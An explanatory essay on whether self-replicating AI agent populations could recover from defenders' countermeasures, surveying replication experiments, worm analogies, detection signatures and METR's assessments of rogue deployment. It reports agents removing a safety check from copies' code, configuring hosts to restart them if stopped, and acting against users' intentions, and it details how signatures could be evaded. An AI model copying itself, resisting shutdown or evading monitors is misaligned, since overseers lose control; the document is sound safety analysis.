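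Bell distinguishes evolutionary rescue from plasticity, an organism's ability to cope with new conditions without genetic change, and notes that plasticity can also prevent extinction. A frozen model that reads and reasons can respond in many more ways than a bacterium, so the biological argument about identical genes may be a poor guide to whether a population of such agents would survive.

Chance also matters much less in software. Muñoz-Alía and colleagues put the probability of a dangerous measles virus that escapes the vaccine emerging by accident at almost zero, but a programmer can deliberately change five things in an agent at once, test the result and release it the same day. Bacteria sometimes pass resistance genes directly to one another, and agents that can communicate could pass on a working method much faster, as a few lines of text.

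Measles also spreads more slowly than the Slammer worm did. About two weeks pass between one case and the cases it causes, so vaccinators can still contain an outbreak after they notice it, whereas the filters against Slammer came too late.

How well defenders could suppress an AI agent may depend on how many of its shared traits they can target at once. If they recognise it only by its weights file, a small change to that file might let it escape, as a single mutation can let influenza escape immunity. If they can also recognise its network traffic, cut off its access to computing power and close the flaws it uses, a new version would have to get around all of these at once. That would make it more like measles, which would need several mutations together to escape immunity.

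## Experiments in which AI agents copied themselves

How fast a population of agents grows depends partly on how often copying attempts succeed and how long they take. Since late 2024, several groups have measured both by telling agents to copy themselves in a laboratory. It is harder to measure whether a population would recover after a countermeasure, because someone has to apply one during the experiment, and almost none of these experiments included that step.

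### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that agents built on two openly available models had copied themselves. In March 2025 the group reported a test of 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The group gave each model the same scaffold, ten trials and a short instruction to copy itself into another container, an isolated compartment that behaves like a separate computer. A trial succeeded if the model and the scaffold were both running in the new container and responded to a greeting.

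Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, which the group treats as crossing a "red line". The two best, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A system built on Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 90%. Across models, though, success rose with general ability, and no system succeeded if its model scored below 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark.

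The agents did not have to break into anything. The instruction included the access key for the new container, their own files included scripts for starting the model, and both containers ran on one powerful server. But the researchers left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agents had to notice what was missing and install it. Some also shut down other programs that interfered.

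Nobody opposed the agents in the main test. The time limit, 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones, represented how long a supervisor would take to notice. The group also tried harder variants, and some runs succeeded in each. In one, which the group calls "self-adaptation", the target machine lacked tools, disk space or normal network access. These shortages existed from the start, so they made installation harder but did not test whether the agents could recover from a countermeasure. In another, the agent had instructions to avoid being shut down. A shutdown command is a form of opposition, but the test did not include a defender who would try something else if the command failed.

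OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested separate steps of replication and concluded that their models posed little risk. The Fudan researchers suspect that those tests did not bring out the models' full ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests the steps separately, in a set of evaluations called RepliBench. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task.

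Agents did well at obtaining computing power but worse at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI warns that an agent could pass every task and still be unable to do the whole job. Because the tasks were separate, they also didn't create a population of copies for a defender to reduce. Air and colleagues cite later AISI figures in which measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no agent try to replicate spontaneously.

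*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves under operational pressure. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to do so when given access to a cluster run with Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across many machines. Starting extra copies is a normal operation on such a cluster. The pressure was part of the task, and nobody was searching for the copies, so the result concerns the agents' tendency to replicate, not their ability to survive.

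### Copying after a break-in

The chain from Canada to India was one successful run. Air and colleagues ran over 1,000 trials, most of them in containers, to measure how often an agent could break into a machine and install a working copy there. A trial succeeded if the copied model answered questions while running on the machine that the agent had taken over.

On the first target, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47 (19%) and Qwen3.6-35B in 4 of 31 (13%). An older model, Qwen3.5-35B, failed in all 25. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 7%. A copy that refuses adds nothing to the population, but refusals are a weak defence because anyone can retrain an openly available model not to refuse.

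The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). The 81% measures Opus's skill at the task, not the rate at which Opus could multiply. The machine it took over ran Qwen, a weaker model that would have to make the next copy at its own, lower success rate.

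Three generations of Claude show which part of the job was difficult.

| Runs that reached each stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Model answered questions | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could all take over the target almost every time. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the installed model to answer. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, largely overcame both problems. Newer models would probably do better on targets as easy as these.

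Copies of copies succeeded less often. In the second generation, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%), and in the third, in 6 of 94 (6%), or 6 of 421 if refusals count as failures. Each generation faced a target with a different flaw, so the lower success rates do not necessarily mean that copies lose ability. In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new generation from a saved copy. When the copy had to launch the next attempt itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

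Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If an agent makes one attempt an hour and a third of its attempts succeed, it produces a successor about every three hours, so defenders without a shared signature would have about that long to isolate each copy. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the three-hour figure assumes an unlimited supply of machines like those in the laboratory. The agent's instructions included the target's address, and the target needed a graphics processor with enough memory for the model, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

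The targets were also unusually easy to take over. They stored login details where real applications rarely do, and none had a web application firewall or an intrusion detection system. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He considered the research valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

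Air and colleagues concede that the targets lacked normal defences, but reply that agents are getting better at breaking in anyway and that the experiment is about what happens after a break-in. That is a fair reply if the question is whether an agent can install a working copy of itself. But the experiment included no defenders who could try to shut the agent down, so it gives much less support to co-author Jeffrey Ladish's warning that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI because it could spread to thousands of computers.

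Other experts, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, worried more about criminals using agents to automate known methods than about an AI spreading on its own initiative. A criminal could supply some of what the researchers supplied, such as the instruction and a list of targets, but the owners of those targets could still respond.

### Copying onto cheap devices

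If copies could run only on machines with powerful graphics processors, defenders would have relatively few places to search. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, therefore tested much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried. In another, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so it was split among them. People rather than an agent did the splitting. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often only parts of words) a second.

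At that speed, an agent would need 71 to 150 hours to set up one new copy, according to a Chinese account of the work, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026). That corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The setup time fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation of a doubling time of days, and would give defenders far longer to react than in the experiments with graphics processors.

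The researchers also considered a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes and routers. According to another Chinese report, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), they estimated that it could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined speed equal to about 40 Nvidia H100 processors. So a very large population could have little computing power. Each copy would also depend on 15 devices at once. If each device had a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, a copy would lose at least one on about 14% of days and would need a way to replace it.

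*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate experiment that tested the full copying cycle on a simulated network of eight Android devices. An AI worm planted on one device had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only openly available model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the fifth.

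The devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The set-up also included no defender. GLM-5.2, the model that directed the worm, did not spread. It ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The model installed on the devices had only 8 billion parameters. Switching off that one server would have left the worm without GLM-5.2.

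Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux, raised several of these points on X. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents and that the agents were explicitly told to spread. Those instructions matter little if the concern is a worm that somebody releases on purpose. The open devices and the separate server are more serious weaknesses, because the agents did not have to break into the devices and the whole population would fail if the server did.

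The researchers had already conceded much of this, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Their warning is about the near future, and they estimate that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate. The estimate relies on an index of general capability, so a model that reaches GLM-5.2's score might still be worse at copying itself.

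Models small enough for a single cheap device are much less reliable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, about as much as one of the TV boxes has, and gave it three devices to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights did not change, but the later copies had more text to work from. Such notes could help a population recover from a countermeasure if a copy that found a way around it could tell the others. The experiment did not test this, because the hardware, though unfamiliar to the agents, did not change in response to them.

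### An experiment that would measure recovery

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, comes closest to testing agents against an opponent. In its self-replication test, an automated process keeps removing services, and the agent has to notice each loss and restore what was removed. The test therefore measures persistence under pressure. But the process repeats one action and does not adjust to block the method the agent used last time, so an agent could do well by restarting the same service in the same way each time.

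An experiment that measures adaptation would need defenders who respond to what the agents do. It could build on the copying task of Air and colleagues. Researchers would set up an isolated network of several hundred machines with ten kinds of weakness among them, release a few copies, and let them spread undisturbed long enough to measure their normal success rate. Defenders would then study a captured copy, patch the weakness that allowed most of the break-ins, and block any pattern the copies shared. They would repeat this after each generation of copies, using whatever methods then seemed best.

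The experiment would mainly measure the recovery time, written A in the population models. If the first patch cut the success rate from 33% to 10%, and twelve hours later the rate was back at 30% with losses no higher than before, A would be about twelve hours. Patches and signatures would need separate trials, since A could differ between them.

Interpreting the result would require several comparisons. A conventional worm with a fixed list of methods should go through the same test, since it might also appear to recover by reaching machines with unpatched weaknesses. Another group of agents should face no defenders, in case success falls simply because the easy machines run out. A third should start on a network that already has all the patches. If those agents do just as badly as the ones that met the patches halfway through, the problem is the harder network rather than the change. The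 researchers could also let only some agents pass notes to later copies, to see whether recovery depends on the notes. The worm of Guan and colleagues, which can read new security advisories as it runs, would be an obvious candidate for the test.

The choice of weaknesses could determine the result in advance, because no agent will recover if defenders can close every way in, and nearly all will if nine easy ways remain after the first patch. The researchers would therefore have to vary how many weaknesses stay open and how hard they are to exploit, and report the recovery time for each case.

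Such an experiment needs many more attempts than the ten per system in the Fudan study. For an agent that normally succeeds 33% of the time, about 100 attempts before the countermeasure and 100 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of its success rate. For one that succeeds 81% of the time, about 20 of each would be enough. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for a suitable machine, and each attempt uses two machines for up to an hour, so 200 attempts would cost at most about $800. The comparison groups would multiply that cost several times, and the defenders' working time would probably cost more than the machines.

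Researchers could use a measured recovery time as A in the condition from the population models (growth rate × response lag > decline rate × A). If the population grew at a rate of 0.3 per hour before each countermeasure and shrank at 0.2 per hour after it, a population that recovered in twelve hours would grow overall whenever defenders took more than eight hours to respond. Owners of real machines have often taken weeks to install a patch. If recovery took three months at the same rates, the population would grow overall only if the response lag exceeded two months.

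A realistic response lag has to come from real outbreaks, because defenders in the laboratory would be watching from the start and would control every machine. A recovery time measured in the laboratory would also apply only to the model and scaffold tested. Claude's success rate on the simpler copying task rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so researchers would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models.

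## Whether copies of a frozen model act and stay alike

The worms of 2001 to 2004 could be contained because every copy used the same methods, so a measure that stopped one copy could stop the rest. This may not be true of copies of a frozen AI model. They can behave differently from the start because they encounter different machines, and they can become less alike as they collect notes, edit their own code or receive a newer model.

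### Fifteen runs of an AI worm

Guan and colleagues recorded in detail how copies of one model behave as they spread. In each of 15 seven-day runs, they released a single agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. On average, the worm (the agent and its copies) identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70% of the network) and installed a running copy on 20.4. The paper reports 73.8% control because it counts only the machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The longest line of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

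Most attempts failed. Over the 15 runs, the copies made 954 attempts on individual machines. They identified the right weakness in 785 of these, gained full control in 346 and installed a copy in 306, or about a third. The worm made up for this by trying again. On one machine, only 9 of 44 attempts succeeded, but the worm still took it in 9 of the 15 runs.

Code Red exploited a single flaw, so one patch blocked it. The machines on this network had different weaknesses, so a patch for one flaw would usually have protected only one machine. The way into 18 of the 33 machines was a problem such as a default password, a reused login or a badly written in-house program. None of these involved a published software flaw, and no vendor issues patches for them.

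A conventional worm carrying dozens of prepared attacks could also survive a single patch. But prepared attacks work best against published flaws, which look much the same everywhere. A worm has to examine an in-house program before it can exploit a mistake in it. The AI worm recognised both kinds of weakness about equally well, at 80% for published flaws and 83% for the rest.

No defender responded during the runs. The machines kept ordinary logs but had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall. Each had at least one exploitable weakness, and each could reach all the others. The runs show copies fitting their methods to different machines, but they therefore don't show whether copies could recover from a countermeasure. The Live Science headline *'You can't patch your way out of it'* is true of a single patch, but nobody has tested whether it is true when defenders close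 many weaknesses at once.

### What the copies remembered and changed

Crawley and Tanaka define one member of an agent population as a model combined with memory, tools and computing power. Even when the model is frozen, the other three can change.

In Guan and colleagues' worm, the scaffold (the program around the model) kept a text record of what the agent had learned about the network, each machine and each suspected weakness. After several failures in a row, the scaffold made the agent switch to another line of attack. The researchers added this rule because the model otherwise persisted with approaches that could not work. Much of the worm's flexibility therefore came from the scaffold, and the same model in a simpler one might repeat one mistake indefinitely.

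The copies also shared what they learned. A password that one copy found went into a common store, where another copy could use it moments later on a different machine. Each new copy received a list of the remaining targets. A copy that started on the sixth day could therefore succeed where the first copy had failed, even though the two had identical weights.

On the three machines whose flaws became public after the model's training, the copies took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. They read about the flaws in a searchable knowledge base, which the researchers had supplied because the test network had no internet connection. Outside the laboratory, the agents would have to collect such documents themselves, or a person would have to keep supplying them. If a person did, defenders would face an author who updates the worm, as with Conficker.

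Some copies changed the agent's program without being told to. In early experiments, new copies failed to start on certain operating systems because a safety check failed to detect that they were inside the laboratory. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, removed the check from the new copy's code and started it. In two other cases, a copy set up its host to restart the agent if somebody stopped it. These changes resemble adaptation on a small scale because they overcame obstacles. However, the failed starts were caused by a programming mistake, not by a defender who could respond to the fix. If an edited copy passes on its own files, its descendants will carry the edit.

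The nearest thing to a defence happened by accident, in a run that the researchers excluded from their results. They had left a file of administrator passwords in the worm's code, and the copies found it and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, and a second wave followed. The surviving copy still had the passwords and nobody had changed them, so it could spread again without adapting. Code Red restarted in much the same way from machines with wrong clocks.

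### What identical copies have in common

In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's software was a security risk because most computers ran the same software and had the same flaws, so one attack could spread to nearly all of them. Engineers call this a "monoculture", a word borrowed from farming. When the attackers are identical AI agents, they are the monoculture, and defenders can look for a weakness that all the agents share.

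*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in legitimate teams of agents. If all the agents run on one model, they can fail together on the same input, so adding agents improves reliability less than it would if they failed independently.

Most measurements compare different models rather than copies of one model, and even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For two closely related versions of the Llama model, the figure was 97%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different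 companies had built them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for programming, where a vote among five models improved results by less than half as much as independent errors would have allowed. A worm author who mixed several models would therefore gain some variety, but less than the number of models suggests.

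Copies of one model should be more alike than different models are. Randomness in word choice makes their output vary, but perhaps not by much. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which the code a model wrote varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the prompt or the randomness settings did not remove this sameness.

Copies may also be poor at dividing up a search. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared people and language models in games that rewarded players either for making the same choice or for making different ones. The models were much better than people at matching one another but much worse at choosing differently. Guan and colleagues used a scaffold that reserved each target for one copy and recorded failed approaches, so the model did not have to divide the search itself.

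All this evidence comes from short tasks. A break-in takes many steps, so two copies that differ slightly at the start may end up doing very different things. Jo (2026) also points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can fail together without sharing any particular defect, simply because some questions are hard for every model. How much agreement counts as excessive depends on what the researcher assumes independent models would do.

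The results for individual machines in Guan and colleagues' experiment are ambiguous in the same way. The worm took over one machine in all 15 attempts, but another in only 1 of 54. It succeeded in only 10 of 222 attempts on the four most resistant machines, and those attempts made up more than a fifth of all the attempts the copies made. The model could have blind spots that these machines expose, or the machines could be difficult to break into. Running a different model against the same machines would help to tell which.

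### Which shared traits could serve as a signature

A signature has to be common to all copies, rare elsewhere and easy to check automatically. Some traits that identical agents share meet these requirements much better than others.

| Shared trait | How defenders could use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Compare files on a suspect machine with a captured copy | Lawful users have the same public file, and a small change defeats an exact match |
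| Large transfers and heavy computing | Look for unexplained downloads and use of graphics processors | Copies that send their questions to a model elsewhere need neither |
| Download source | Remove the file or watch who fetches it | Other sites may hold the same file |
| Network habits of the scaffold | Filter matching traffic | An edit to the scaffold can change them |
| Blind spots | Predict which machines the copies will probably fail to enter | They do not reveal which machines have copies |
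| Reactions to particular inputs | Plant decoys that mislead or expose the copies | Copies with different memories may react differently |

The network behaviors come closest to the signatures that worked against older worms. Guan and colleagues report that their copies consistently sent regular messages to other machines through unusual ports, added login keys automatically, and used the same passwords on one machine after another. Defenders could write rules to detect all three behaviors. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could use the same model to find ways to avoid detection.

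Weights files are conspicuous mainly because of their size. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and takes more than an hour to transfer at 100 megabits a second. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) expects the size of current models to make covert spread easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. The model that Guan and colleagues used needed a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years, most with enough memory, so suitable machines are numerous, but few are in ordinary homes and offices.

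However, not every copy needs to carry the model's weights. Only five of the 33 machines in the experiment represented computers with a graphics processor, and even those did not run the model in the main runs. Every copy sent its requests back through the chain of earlier copies to the first machine, which forwarded them to a pool of 30 processors outside the target network. The researchers write that the worm has no single point of failure because copies can redirect their requests if one machine goes down. The main runs did not test this, and switching off the pool would have left every copy without a model. In a separate test, where the agent was given administrator access in advance, it installed the model on a machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

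Decoys would exploit the copies' sensitivity to the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research showing that inputs designed to make one model fail often work on other models with a similar structure. If a misleading file on a decoy server wasted one copy's time, it would probably waste the time of many others. A shared memory would spread a false password to every copy, but it would also spread a warning about the decoy.

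Defenders who capture a working copy could also run the same model and scaffold on an isolated replica of their own network, see which machines it enters, and fix those first. Guan and colleagues recommend that organisations use AI to search for their own weaknesses, and using the attacker's model would focus the search on the weaknesses it is best at finding. Because copies vary in their choices and memories, the test would show which machines are most at risk but would not predict exactly what the next copy will do.

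### Whether exact copies can evolve

Exact copying of a weights file rules out natural selection, so Hintze looked for other ways a language model could reproduce and asked whether any would let it evolve at an affordable cost.

In one approach, a model passes on a program for training its successor. Hintze used tiny models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, that had memorised such a program. Each model wrote the program out, sometimes with errors. Running this text trained a new model to repeat it, including any errors that had not broken the program. In a population of 100 models, the average share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, because accurate copiers left more working descendants. In another experiment, a line of models evolved a perfect controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks after 107 steps.

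These models met the conditions for Darwinian evolution, but each generation needed a complete training run. They also lost information that did not affect their reproduction. One line carried 100 facts of this kind, and after 300 steps its models could answer only 84 of the questions about them.

Hintze also tried copying the weights with small random changes, which requires no training. At each of four mutation rates, 100 populations ran for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers' average score in the block game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stopped rising. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that introduced the changes, and exact copying took over.

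Hintze ran a test with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is one of the smallest available. A successor that started with random weights was trained on 2 billion tokens of the parent model's output, which took about two days on a high-end data-centre processor. On standard tests, the successor had about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing. Training 100 successors more thoroughly, on 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

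Exact copying takes far less compute than training a successor, and it loses nothing. Selection also tends to favour it, because most random changes are harmful. A population that spreads by copying its weights would therefore probably keep them fixed, which supports one of the assumptions behind the comparison with worms.

Hintze did not test an agent that copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy a little more on a collection of texts. If each copy inherited this collection and altered it, the population could vary without losing the model's existing abilities. This extra training takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. It is the most plausible way for a capable model's weights to change without a person's help, but nobody yet knows how well it would work.

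### Agents made of short text files

The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that can vary very easily, because an OpenClaw agent can edit the text files that define it and copy passages from another agent's files. In Hintze's first experiment, every copying error broke the program, since a computer cannot run code with a garbled command. A language model can still follow English instructions with a missing word or an extra paragraph, so many more changes would survive for selection to act on.

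The essay predicts that two processes will work together. Each agent will try to get around the obstacles it meets, and the agents that spread most successfully will leave the most copies of their altered files. Over time, the population could become more inclined to spread and better at it, up to the limit set by the underlying model. The essay describes no population in which this has happened.

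The benefit of such changes depends on how often one of them defeats a countermeasure. In the worked example from the population models, 29,800 copies were active when the countermeasures arrived after 20 days, and the population would still add about 6,000 new copies as it declined. If one new copy in a thousand carried an edit that restored the original rates of success and loss, about six such copies would appear. Each would have a four-in-five chance of founding a lasting line, so the population would almost certainly recover. If only one in a million carried such an edit, the chance of recovery would be about half a percent, and if every copy were exact, it would be zero.

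An agent's edits to its own files could be useful more often than a virus's mutations are, because the agent can read about a problem before it changes anything. But it can also misdiagnose the problem, and a harmful edit would pass to its copies as easily as a useful one. Only experiments can establish how often the edits are useful.

The essay still considers agents of this kind less dangerous than models that copy their own weights, because a model capable of that would be advanced enough for an AI takeover to be a real risk. It compares the likely harm from text-file agents to that of computer viruses and recommends acting early, since defenders may be able to stop such a population before it has time to evolve. The calculation also supports acting early. If the population peaked at 550 copies instead of 29,800, an edit that occurs once in a thousand copies would rescue it less than 10%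 of the time.

### Replacing the model with a newer one

A person can change a population of agents even if the agents cannot adapt. Text-file agents can switch to another model or provider while keeping their character and instructions. If an agent carries its own weights, someone can download a newer public model, change the scaffold's model setting, and release the agent again.

Conficker's author had to write each new way of spreading into the worm. An AI agent's author could instead swap in a newer model, which may find new methods by itself. Guan and colleagues' worm used a public model from 2025 without further training, so its author would not need to train the replacement either. The gain could be large, since success at a copying task rose from 6% to 81% across three generations of Claude within nine months.

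A replacement model must fit the available hardware, and it may work badly with a scaffold designed for the old one. Copies already running can receive it only if the author still has a way to communicate with them, and defenders can attack that channel, as they did with Conficker and Emotet. Otherwise the new version has to spread from scratch. Replacing the model also leaves the scaffold unchanged, so filters that detect patterns in the scaffold's network traffic could still work, although a rule that recognises the old weights file would not.

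An agent might upgrade itself. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested already downloaded a model from a public website instead of copying the one on their own machine. If an agent were instructed to download the best public model that fits the machine, later copies would be more capable than earlier ones as new models came out, even if the instruction never changed.

### How narrow the non-adapting case is

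A population of AI agents would be non-adapting in the full sense only under several conditions:

- Nobody updates the agents or releases a new version.
- The copies cannot make useful changes to their model, scaffold or instructions.
- They cannot find a new working method from their memory or from outside information.
- The defences also block the other methods that the model already knows.

The old worms met the first three conditions between releases because their code could not learn. For an AI agent to meet them, someone would have to deliberately restrict it, for example by making its files read-only and erasing its memory after each attempt. Even then, if one attack failed, the model might be able to break in by other methods. Whether those methods still work depends on how well the network is defended, so the same agent could be non-adapting on a well-maintained network and recover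 easily on a neglected one.

An agent also needs some of the same abilities to spread as it would need to recover. Copying itself to an unfamiliar machine often means reading an error message, working out what is missing and trying something else. Guan and colleagues gave their agent ready-made tools for installing copies, but it still relied on the model to solve problems when the tools failed. An agent that could not solve such problems would spread poorly across varied machines. It could do better on millions of identical devices with the same weakness, where a fixed routine is enough. Such a population would most resemble the old worms, and one patch or signature could affect nearly all of it.

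A capable agent may still recover slowly or only in part. The model in the worm of Guan and colleagues needed its scaffold to make it abandon failing approaches, and almost every attempt on some machines failed. But a capable agent can read, remember and choose among methods, so frozen weights alone are not a reason to assume it will stay suppressed. The record of the old worms is a better guide to simple agents with a fixed routine and no author maintaining them, which are probably a small part of what people could build with current models.

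## Assessments of whether defenders could shut an AI population down

Every copy of an AI agent needs a machine to run on, a model to answer its requests and a network connection. Companies and governments control much of this, so they might be able to shrink a population even if its agents kept finding new ways to break into computers. Several researchers have asked how much of this defenders could cut off, and how quickly.

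### METR's argument with and without adaptation

METR made an early assessment in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In its scenario, agents outside anyone's control acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and coordinate over the internet. METR concluded that authorities could not practically shut down the hidden clusters of computers that such agents would run on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists adapting to shutdown attempts among the abilities the scenario requires.

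Most of the early steps don't require the ability to adapt. Someone can publish or steal a model's weights regardless of the model's abilities, and in laboratory tests, agents given one unchanging instruction have copied themselves to undefended machines.

Paying for computers is harder. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that copies that support themselves must earn enough to cover computing, storage and transaction fees. At the rental price of $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give, one machine costs $720 to $1,440 a month, and 10,000 machines cost $88 million to $175 million a year. A fixed population has only the ways of earning money that it started with, so its income stops once job platforms and payment companies recognise and block them. If each copy holds 30 days' rent in reserve, all of them will be gone within 30 days, even if defenders never find the machines.

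Copies on hijacked machines pay no rent, so METR's argument about them depends on their staying hidden. A copy can hide without adapting, and one on a machine that nobody inspects could last for years, as the Slammer worm did. But the population has to take over more machines to grow, and its methods work much less often once defenders have had time to respond. If the agents cannot adapt, METR's argument therefore supports a small population surviving for a long time, but a large one only until countermeasures are in wide use.

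Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation also implies that the population cannot grow, even if every break-in attempt succeeds, when the loss rate μ is at least as high as κ, the number of copies that each success adds. If each success adds one copy, defenders only have to remove the average copy before it completes one attempt. That would give them days against copies on cheap TV boxes, but at most an hour against the faster agents that ran on graphics processors. Cooperation helps the agents, because a population above its critical size can keep growing with fixed tactics.

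*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also assumes that the agents can adapt. It describes a swarm of modestly capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, and gives three reasons why the swarm would be hard to eradicate: the copies are everywhere, they replicate, and they adapt to evade defenders. Only the first two reasons apply to agents that cannot adapt.

If an AI works against its pursuers, he recommends that authorities escalate step by step, from isolating single systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. For accidents, he prefers circuit breakers, which are cheaper to prepare and cut systems off automatically, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. A replicator that cannot adapt fits neither category well. A circuit breaker could stop it because it would not react, but it would start spreading again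 after the reset unless somebody had cleaned or patched the machines.

### Unauthorised agents inside four AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers February and March of that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

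According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies could plausibly have started a minimal deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. They did show some willingness to break rules. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

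80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He estimated that the company would catch such a model within days, or at most weeks, and would undo most of what it had done. To last longer, an agent would have to complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake while investigators compared cloud logs, billing records and its transcripts. Rein also wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for a hostile agent, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs, though four days is a short time to start a business.

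These results suggest that the agents of early 2026 would have recovered poorly from a determined response. They don't measure recovery, because METR judged the agents' capabilities rather than running repeated rounds of countermeasures against a spreading population.

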